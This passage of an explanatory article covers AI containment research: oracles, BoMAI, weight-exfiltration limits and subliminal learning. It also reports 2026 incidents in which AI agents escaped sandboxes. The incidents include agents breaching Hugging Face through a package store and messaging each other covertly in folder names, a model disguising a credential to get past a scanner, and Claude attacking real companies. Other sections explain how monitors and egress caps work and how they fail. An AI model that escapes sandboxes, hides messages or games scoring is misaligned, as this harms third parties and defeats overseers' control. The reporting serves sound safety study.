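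Heitzig's design would remove the oracle's choice of answer but not its influence on readers. A fixed mathematical rule determines the set of probabilities the oracle reports. The set must contain every probability that could result from people adopting all or part of it, and no others. In his example, the startup has a 40% chance if the oracle gives no answer. The smallest such set runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few isolated values up to 40%. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling value also leaves the oracle no choice, but its set runs from 10% to 90%, which would tell the founder very little.

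### Which questions a program can score

Counterfactual oracles can answer only questions whose answers someone can score later. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, they have to test the treatment whenever an erasure happens, or the oracle has no reason to get the answer right. Likewise, a laboratory can usefully ask "Would it be safe to release you?" only if it is willing to release the oracle after an erasure. Nobody can score an answer about whether a law is just, because no later measurement will settle it.

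Scoring can also be slow. If the system erases one answer in 100, it takes about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. If the question is whether patients will be alive in five years, each score takes five years.

In *Contest*, a 2019 forum post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. His own example was choosing among a million AI safety projects. People would ask the oracle which team it expected to beat the others most consistently. They would commit to funding two randomly chosen teams for a year if the answer was erased before anyone saw it, and then judge which had done better. The scoring can safely use human judgement because the judges have not read the answer. However, training an oracle this way would be too slow to be practical, because the random pair would include the oracle's chosen team in only one of every 500,000 erasures.

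According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle had it report what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. Wei Dai won the prize for suggestions of this kind. One entry asked the oracle to predict the most popular posts on an AI safety forum over a future period, so that researchers could read them early. After an erasure, a program would compare the predicted posts with the ones people actually wrote.

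Comparing two essays takes a much more complicated program than subtracting two numbers. The entry acknowledges that the oracle might write text that attacks the program, in which case a simpler one would be needed. If the attack worked, the oracle could get a high score for a false answer, or even escape through the scoring computer. Nobody could catch this by reading the hidden answer, because the design depends on nobody reading it. The safe width of the channel therefore depends on what a secure program can score.

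Another entry shows how an honest oracle could pass on a dangerous message. People promise that if they don't see the oracle's answer, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message. If a hostile AI took over during the week, it could write the message instead, and the oracle would correctly predict it and deliver it to people in the present. If people kept asking new oracles during each waiting period, the message could come from much further in the future. One commenter suggested that after erasing an answer about the next N days, people should use no oracles for N days. This would prevent messages from being relayed from beyond those N days, but a hostile AI that appeared within them could still get a message through.

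### A second oracle, or a second goal

The design would also fail if someone asked another oracle the same question after an erasure. If the system erases the first oracle's answer about company 20, investors might ask a second oracle and publish its answer of 6. The company would then make 7.8. A first oracle that expected this would predict about 7.8 instead of what the company would make if nobody listened to an oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again, but a laboratory that followed this rule could not stop its competitors from asking their own oracles.

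The design also assumes that the oracle's only goal is its reward for the current question. A commenter on *Contest* called it "incredibly dangerous" if the oracle has any ulterior motive, such as helping later oracles to control events. If the system erases one answer in 100, a manipulative answer reaches readers 99 times for each time it lowers the oracle's reward. Erasing answers more often would penalize manipulation more often, but people would lose more of the answers they wanted.

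An oracle with another goal might not have to give up much accuracy to pursue it, either. If the correct answer were 6 and it wrote 6.0007, the squared error would be less than a millionth, and the extra digits could carry a hidden message. Rounding every answer to a whole number would remove that message, but there is no equally simple way to remove one from an essay.

Another comment on the contest points out that the derivation shows which answer earns the most reward, but not which network training will produce. Many networks might predict well on the erased answers, including some that have learned to pursue some other goal.

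### An operator sealed in with the AI

The second design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), allows a long conversation but keeps it from affecting the outside world until the AI has received all the reward it cares about. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) introduced BoMAI, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter developed it further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

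A human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer. At each step the AI displays some text, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The AI tries to maximise its total reward for the current *episode*, which ends before the door opens. If the operator asks to leave early, the AI gets zero for every remaining step. In an episode of 100 steps with an average reward of 0.8, the AI would lose 48 points by persuading the operator to leave after step 40, and nothing the operator did outside could restore them.

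The room has to keep the conversation from affecting the world while the episode is running. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the chamber and another between the boxes. A metal cage around the outside blocks radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams and cannot touch the computer. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues put this risk to the operator well below the risk of coal mining.

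Vibrations could still pass through the chamber's solid supports. The designers would damp them and mask the rest with random noise so that no more than a chosen number of bits could leave during an episode. Cohen and colleagues sketch how to do this but leave the engineering unsolved. They think a nation or a large company could afford the room. The limit on bits applies only to what passes through the walls, so the AI and the operator can talk freely.

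### What the theorem on unambitiousness proves

In this room, power over the outside world is useless to the AI, but the AI has to learn that. If nobody has ever tampered with the computer's memory, the AI's experience fits two theories equally well. One is that its reward is the number the operator enters. The other is that its reward is whatever number ends up in the memory, which someone might change after the door opens. An AI that believed the second theory could try to trick the operator into arranging for the number to be changed later.

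Cohen and colleagues give BoMAI a bias towards models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens needs memory only for the room. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is ½, 20 extra units make a model about a million times less likely at the start, other things being equal.

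They call a model *benign* if the rewards in it do not depend on outside events that the AI's actions in the same episode have caused. The theorem is

lim(β→0) P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI's model is always benign) = 1.

Strengthening the penalty on memory can make it as likely as desired that BoMAI will eventually stop predicting any benefit from influencing the outside world. Cohen and colleagues call such an AI *unambitious*. They also prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whose help it needs less and less.

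These results depend on strong assumptions. BoMAI's initial candidate models must include a true model of the world, so it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The proof that it becomes unambitious also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.

To look for evidence on the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues compared the size of ten simulated control tasks with the width of the smallest network that did well at each. A task with 2 state variables needed a network 20 units wide, and one with 24 variables needed 400. But a task with 3 variables needed only 8 units, and a harder version of the 24-variable task needed 1,600. The results fit the assumption loosely, and Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

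The theorem also describes only what happens eventually. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough to make plans for the outside world, which is plausible but unproven. The theorem applies to an algorithm that by definition maximises the reward for the episode, so it does not cover a trained network that has picked up some other goal.

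### What the operator carries out

Even a perfectly unambitious BoMAI has a strong reason to influence the operator, who decides its reward. It might flatter them, make them feel guilty or convince them that it is suffering. It has no reason to care what the operator does after leaving, but they still leave with their memories and any new loyalties. LaMDA won over Blake Lemoine without any sign of a plan, and an AI rewarded for pleasing its operator could do the same by accident.

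The operator also carries out the AI's answers. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will seem correct to the operator but may not be. They do not consider this dangerous, because people could find the mistakes and try again. For example, the operator could use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the last proposal. This seems reasonable for a mathematical proof, but a convincing but faulty dam design could kill people before anyone found the fault.

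BoMAI's designers are more concerned that it might threaten to cause harm outside its box unless the operator gives it a high reward. They answer that it can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But doing nothing would also waste any useful answers from the episode.

Cohen and colleagues propose two variants to make the answers more reliable. In one, two AIs in the same room argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens before they finish. In the other, the AI earns its score by helping the operator predict real events, using a model in which the AI cannot affect their outcomes.

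### Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Nobody appears to have applied either design to a current language model. Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable". The closest recent work is on *Scientist AI*, a proposed system that would predict events without goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for it but acknowledges that even an AI built only to predict could choose among several self-fulfilling answers.

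In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take a solution from work on oracles. In training, they would ask the AI only hypothetical questions about its own answers, such as how likely an event would be if the AI answered 10%, and how likely if it answered 90%. This is meant to keep the AI from learning which real answers lead to which results. They say that evaluating such questions accurately is still an open problem.

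*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the possibility that the AI has goals beyond its reward. Earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that had already been built. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues instead want to "train the AI within the box" so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. Training would use a fixed set of data and would never reward the AI for what happened after people used its predictions. The data would record most text as something a particular person wrote, so that the AI treats people's goals as facts to explain and does not adopt them.

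They prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do about equally well in training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. To use invented figures, if one such predictor in a million were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most 100 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are both small, but they don't measure either one in a real system.

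The limit covers harm that would take many coordinated errors by the predictor, but not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of the predictor. When several self-fulfilling predictions are possible, separate software would choose among them using written rules that people can audit, and Heitzig offers his sets as one such rule. *AI Safety* (September 2026) still describes Scientist AI as a set of design requirements.

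## Model weights and traits that leave through ordinary output

Even an oracle with no stake in how readers react to its replies sends out text, which is also data. In principle, the replies could carry a copy of the AI's weights. If another model is trained on the replies, it may also pick up some of the first model's traits. Developers can try to stop a copy of the weights from getting out by limiting outgoing traffic, because the copy is so large, but the training text that passes on a trait can fit in a file small enough to email.

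### How long it would take to copy the weights

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. This is modest for a leading model, since Anthropic mentioned "multi-terabyte model weights" in a February 2026 risk report.

A chat window might display 100 *tokens* (words or parts of words) a second. If the model picks each token from a vocabulary of 65,536, a token carries at most log₂ 65,536 = 16 bits, so the window carries at most 1,600 bits per second. At that rate, sending the weights would take 5 billion seconds, or about 158 years.

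A large service runs many conversations at once. If it produces a trillion tokens a day, it sends out up to 16 trillion bits, enough to match the size of the weights in half a day. Users would notice if their replies turned to gibberish, so a smuggler could use only a small share of this traffic. If 0.1% of the bits carried hidden data, copying the weights out would take 500 days.

These figures could be wrong in either direction. Readable text carries far fewer than 16 bits per token, and the thief would have to collect replies sent to many different users. But the thief might settle for a compressed or approximate copy. The biggest assumption is that something puts the weights into the replies. A model normally cannot read its own weights, even though they determine what it writes, much as people cannot list the connections in their own brains. An intruder who controlled the servers might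 be able to read them, and so might an AI agent that had gained access to the files.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold its model weights. The controls are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that the company activated with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Stealing the weights requires moving so much data that the traffic looks unusual, and security systems can then block it. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits until copying the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had taken over much of its systems.

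Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the fuller account, describes the limits as experimental and says the company might eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection. Anthropic also requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights.

RAND, an American research institute, published a report on securing model weights in 2024. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The attackers the report considers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards do not cover those states, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. An AI agent that Anthropic runs on those systems has more in common with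 such an insider than with an outside criminal.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for the highest of five security levels, calls for hardware that caps outgoing traffic even if nobody notices a theft. Developers would set the cap based on the model's size. At 10 billion bits a day, for example, copying out a trillion-parameter model would take at least 800 days. The cap works whatever method the thief uses because, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes.

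Paying customers need the output, so the cap is hard to keep. At 16 bits per token, the imaginary service would reach it in under a minute. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes compressing the output with the help of a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. Copies of the weaker model inside and outside the secure area both predict what the strong model will write, so the secure servers have to send only enough to correct the predictions. In an optimistic case, this might take 0.1 bits per token. A trillion tokens a day would then need 100 billion bits, and a smuggler using 0.1% of that would need about 219 years to get the weights out.

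The post gives about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply guarantee that nobody gets the weights without physically entering the data centre, and about a 60% chance that the limits are worth serious effort as one line of defence. The estimate depends on how many tokens a model writes over its lifetime. Redwood Research thought this number might be about as large as the number of parameters, at least for a developer's best model. The imaginary service would write that many tokens on its first day.

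*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests going further with the most capable models by having them answer only short questions from a less capable model, which would write the full reply for the user. This resembles the low-bandwidth oracle, except that another AI reads the answers.

Progress since then has been partial. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post, says Anthropic still lists egress limits among ten notable controls on its weights, but has redacted caveats on six of the ten without revealing which six. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to test how much isolation would slow work, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

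Limits on traffic also don't prevent misuse of a model where it already runs. Redwood Research points out that an intruder who could not take the weights away might still run the model on the developer's own machines without monitoring.

### Checking that the model wrote the reply

Another defence is to look for replies that someone has altered. A developer who has the weights and a user's request can check whether the model would plausibly have produced a given reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes such checks, and recommends that every message leaving a model's server match a request that came in. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun to attach digital signatures to all its internal token traffic, and these had caught one rare, harmless fault.

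This could expose an intruder who changed words in the replies to smuggle out data, but not a model that chose those words itself, because the reply would be genuine.

### Copying abilities without the weights

Even if nobody can take a model's weights, a competitor can train another model on its replies, a process called *distillation*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as a possible way to recreate a model through the interface customers use. It also cites work in which an attacker recovered approximate weights or details of a model's design from its replies.

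Distillation needs far less data than copying the weights in full. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, the company counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and makes the second model clearly better at high-risk tasks such as coding, cyberattacks or biology. If each transcript has 5,000 tokens, 10,000 of them contain at most 800 million bits, one ten-thousandth as much as the weights. At the cap of 10 billion bits a day, sending them would take about two hours.

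Anthropic therefore changes the model's output before it leaves the box. Users see a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model paraphrases many of the comments the main model writes between tool uses. To test these defences, the company trained models on transcripts. The defences clearly reduced how much those models improved at coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

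### A preference hidden in numbers

In distillation, a model trained on another model's replies learns what those replies visibly show. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pick up a preference from text that never mentions it. They called this *subliminal learning*.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers instruct one model, the *teacher*, to love cats. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train another copy of the same model, the *student*, on about 10,000 of these lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, the student may answer "cat" far more often than it did before this training.

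The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained a student on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they adjusted all its weights, but 87% of the time when they instead trained a very small add-on to the weights using LoRA, a common method that takes little compute.

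Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was a fragile product of LoRA, because it disappeared when they adjusted all the weights and was weak when the LoRA add-on was very small or very large. Feng and colleagues traced part of this pattern to using the same learning rate (the setting that controls how big each adjustment is) for add-ons of every size. When they tuned the rate separately for each size, the smallest add-ons picked up the preference best. With 500,000 lists, students acquired it strongly even when all their weights changed. The later result is more convincing, and it suggests that changing a model only slightly will not keep hidden traits out.

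Training on numbers might in itself make a student favour cats, so researchers compare the student with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) made this comparison with models that also process images. In one test, control students chose the target animal 30.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for students of the biased teacher. The difference is real but much smaller than in the best text experiments.

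### What the numbers carry

Feng and colleagues summarise several competing explanations. In one, the same weights help produce both words and numbers, so making "owl" more likely also makes some unrelated numbers slightly more likely. A student model that learns to produce those numbers then becomes more likely to say "owl".

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the frequencies of the numbers matter. They made artificial lists that used each number about as often as the teacher did but were otherwise unrelated to its answers. These lists transferred 40% to 92% as much of the preference as the real ones in Pythia, a family of small models, but only 5% to 36% as much in OLMo, another family. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling a teacher's numbers across its answers, which kept the frequencies but destroyed the order,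 sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. A program that checked only for unusual frequencies would therefore catch the signal in some models and miss most of it in others.

Tests of the student can also miss the effect. Nief and colleagues trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with a short opening instruction telling the student it was ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when questioned under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen. An overseer who tested it only with the Qwen instruction would conclude that the student had not picked up the trait.

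### How closely related the models must be

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of traits through numbers between models that started from different weights. According to their theory, if two models start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other, on any data, tends to move its weights in the direction the other's weights have moved. If the models start from different weights, the same numbers need not push the weights towards the same trait, which could explain the finding.

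Tang and colleagues have since shown that a shared starting point helps greatly but is not necessary. The table gives the share of students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control, and those students' typical gain.

| Relation of teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
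| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Most of these models were tiny by current standards, with 160 million parameters. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came only after the student had trained so much that its general language ability got worse.

Traits pass between different models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which a teacher model with a favourite country, religion or politician answered everyday requests. A second model was given the favourite and removed answers in which it detected even a subtle sign of it. Student models trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including students from other model families. Later work found faint traces in the remaining text that people and models could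 often spot, so better filters might have prevented some of the transfer.

It is less clear which traits can be transferred this way. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the usual method worked in only one of four models and failed to transfer a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. But Feng and colleagues cite an October 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues that reports transferring learned abilities and *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

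### When a boxed AI's output trains its successor

Overseers might ask a boxed AI for 25,800 worked examples, read them all, find nothing wrong and use them to train the next version. Traits pass on most readily if that version starts from the same base model. The old AI doesn't have to plan this, since the teachers in these experiments passed on a preference while following instructions that didn't ask them to. Training also supplies a receiver that can use the signal, which a lone AI in Schroeder de Witt's argument may lack.

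Letting the AI choose data instead of writing it does not necessarily close this channel. In *logit-linear selection*, researchers take an existing set of questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and use the probabilities of an owl-loving model to decide which examples to keep. Each decision carries at most 1 bit, yet in many of the tests by Feng and colleagues, student models trained on the selected examples came to favour owls. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used the method to pick examples that made student models flattering or misaligned, and the effect carried over to different models. The researchers made these selections by calculation, but a yes/no oracle that screened training data would have the same power over its successor.

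Reading the data is a weak defence. Hadley and Gultepe note in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that standard audits of training data would not catch the signal. Anthropic researchers reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Verifying that the AI wrote the data would not help either, because the trait comes with its genuine output.

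Hu and colleagues take a more promising approach, searching for the instruction that would best explain a teacher's numbers and having the model put it into words. The result named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven older search methods never did. The approach sometimes worked even when students trained on the numbers had acquired no preference, so it could warn overseers before they train anything. However, the proof that the data identify the instruction assumes the teacher was given one, and a boxed AI that acquired a trait in training may have no such instruction to recover.

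### Why a cap on volume does not stop a trait

In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, each answer contained up to ten numbers of at most three digits. A number below 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits, so the 25,800 answers carry at most about 2.6 million bits.

| What leaves the box | Most bits it can carry | Time through one chat window |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 8 trillion | 158 years |
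| 10,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens | 800 million | 5.8 days |
| 25,800 lists of numbers | 2.6 million | 27 minutes |

The preference itself is even smaller, since choosing one animal from a list of 1,024 takes 10 bits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) supports the idea that the signal is simple, because its student acquired nearly the full preference by matching only 500 randomly chosen coordinates of the teacher's internal state.

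A cap that protects the weights for years would let the lists through almost at once. To spread 2.6 million bits over a year, overseers would have to limit the AI to one yes/no answer every 12 seconds, and some student models needed only 10,000 lists. Controlling how the output is used would work better. If only humans read the AI's answers, no model can learn from them. If overseers must train a successor on the answers, starting from a different base model should weaken the transfer, though the experiments with prose and selected examples suggest that this would not always prevent it.

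## The sandbox escapes of 2026

Developers who cap an AI's output or screen its training data are protecting channels they opened on purpose. In 2026, several of them found that models in training or testing sandboxes had reached the outside world in ways nobody intended. Some of those sandboxes depended on a service that was connected to the internet.

### An alarm at Alibaba and an email from Mythos

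A case reported in March had happened by the end of 2025. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME to work with computer systems. The team described the incident in a paper that AI Productivity, a technology site, dates to 31 December. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the team's training servers, which were probing the internal network, connecting to outside computers and apparently mining cryptocurrency. AI Productivity reports that the team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, then found that the agent was responsible, though nobody had asked it to do any of this.

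ROME could get out because its servers could open connections to the internet, and an open connection carries traffic both ways. The team called the behaviour a side effect of using rewards to train an agent to use tools. That may be right, but mining cryptocurrency would not obviously have helped ROME with its tasks, so this case is harder to explain than most of the later ones. The paper discusses the behaviour in a section on choosing training data for safety.

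In April, Anthropic described a test of an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to the AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity* page, the model had instructions to get past the network restrictions of a secured sandbox and contact a researcher, and it succeeded. A footnote in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* adds that the researcher learned of its success from "an unexpected email" while in a park.

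The testers had asked the model to get out and send a message, so the email was not strictly evidence of an escape. But the model then went beyond its instructions and posted about its exploits on several obscure but public websites, as Futurism reports. This meant that information had left the box without permission. The model itself did not get out, since its weights were on a separate and better protected system. In this test it showed no ability to reach them or any of Anthropic's internal services.

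### A result posted to the wrong site

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI set it the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model's instructions were to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a fault in the sandbox and then submitted its result on GitHub, which earlier models had given up trying to do.

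OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the model's method and used it. Six later record submissions cite it. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, so an idea from one developer's sandbox ended up in the work of a competitor's model. This did no harm, but if the idea had been dangerous, nobody could have recalled it.

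In another task, the same model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked it for using an access credential, it disguised the credential and told the user this was to get past the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model, then built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that looks at a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only cases that OpenAI judged minor.

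### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

A day later, OpenAI disclosed a much larger incident. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be persistent, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

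The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but the agents needed to install software packages. OpenAI therefore let them use Artifactory, a package store that it ran on its own network and that could fetch packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet themselves.

The store also connected agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart, because one could leave a note there and another could find it. In May, an agent in a training run left a note asking for a missing file. OpenAI rebuilt the store in July, which erased the notes, but within days agents were writing messages to one another in folder names.

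OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The folder names were a covert channel much like Lampson's opened and closed files, but far faster. About 973,000 folder names held pieces of files. If each piece had 150 characters, with 6 bits per character, the names held about 876 million bits in total. Over five days, that is roughly 2,000 bits per second, or 20 times the rate that the 1985 US guideline classed as high.

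On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. The next day, agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 server processes, copied some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with its public models or datasets.

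The agents gained nothing from this. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a *flag*. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had concluded from the research paper on ExploitGym that a scoring program would also check how they had obtained each flag, and many attacked Hugging Face to learn more about that program. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

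OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motives somewhat differently. OpenAI emphasises agents looking for solutions online. METR had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% seemed to be trying mainly to understand or reach the scoring program, and about 30% to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR had no time to check these labels closely, and many agents had both motives.

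### Warnings that did not stop the test

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, helped by software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. Its staff had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code, so the staff had to switch to an open-weight model on their own computers. The attacking models were running without safeguards of this kind.

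OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its research systems, where agents had gained control of a cluster of computers. On 20 July, OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its security tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again the next day.

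OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Its timeline shows that other staff had identified the board a week earlier, but the evidence had not reached the people who could have acted on it.

Published figures for the length of the incident differ, mainly because they measure different things. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says the attack lasted two and a half days and that OpenAI took at least a week to realise its models were responsible. Hugging Face later corrected its wording, as Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The activity it could reconstruct lasted about four and a half days, including two and a half inside Hugging Face's own systems. By OpenAI's dates, 12 days passed between the agents' return to the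 internet on 8 July and the discovery on 20 July. Agents had first got online through the package store by 26 May, eight weeks before the discovery.

The outside review covers only part of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine 7 to 13 July. METR says the period began on 26 June, but nearly all its data come from 7 July or later. Either way, the reviewers did not investigate the warnings in May or judge how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

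OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed the package store from the research environment and stopped running the research model. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires automated monitors to read the models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

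### Open connections at Anthropic and elsewhere

Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving three models. In each, Claude was trying to find a hidden flag by breaking into a fictional target. Anthropic's instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left a connection open.

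| Model | What it broke into | Sign that the target was real | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company that shared its name with the fictional target | It recognised a live system | Continued the attack in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company that ran software Claude had published | It noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real | Decided that it was in a simulation and continued |
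| An internal research model | An application it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | The cloud account had nothing to do with the test | Stopped |

Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and at first it tried to get a phone number and the money to pay for one. Anthropic says that these efforts fell short of ideal behaviour whatever Claude believed about its surroundings.

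The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before Anthropic identified them on 24 July. Neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It promised closer monitoring of tests and stricter checks on outside companies, and began discussing an independent review with METR.

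Incidents at Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot had also become public by early August. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, so the failure was in what the model did with that access.

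AISI also objected to several things GPT-5.6 Sol did in a test. OpenAI reports that the model reused an access credential that another laboratory's agent had exposed publicly, and registered accounts with outside services. The model also made a server in the test environment reachable from the internet and put material on it for an attack on part of the test. The attack failed, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

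### Misconfigured tests or deliberate violations

Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Claude went online through an open path after Anthropic had told it that none existed. It used basic methods and kept working on its assigned task. In an exercise about breaking into computers, a realistic company might well be part of the exercise. The title of Chan's news report, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), gives a different impression. The incidents were escapes because nobody had authorised the access, but Claude did not have to break out of anything.

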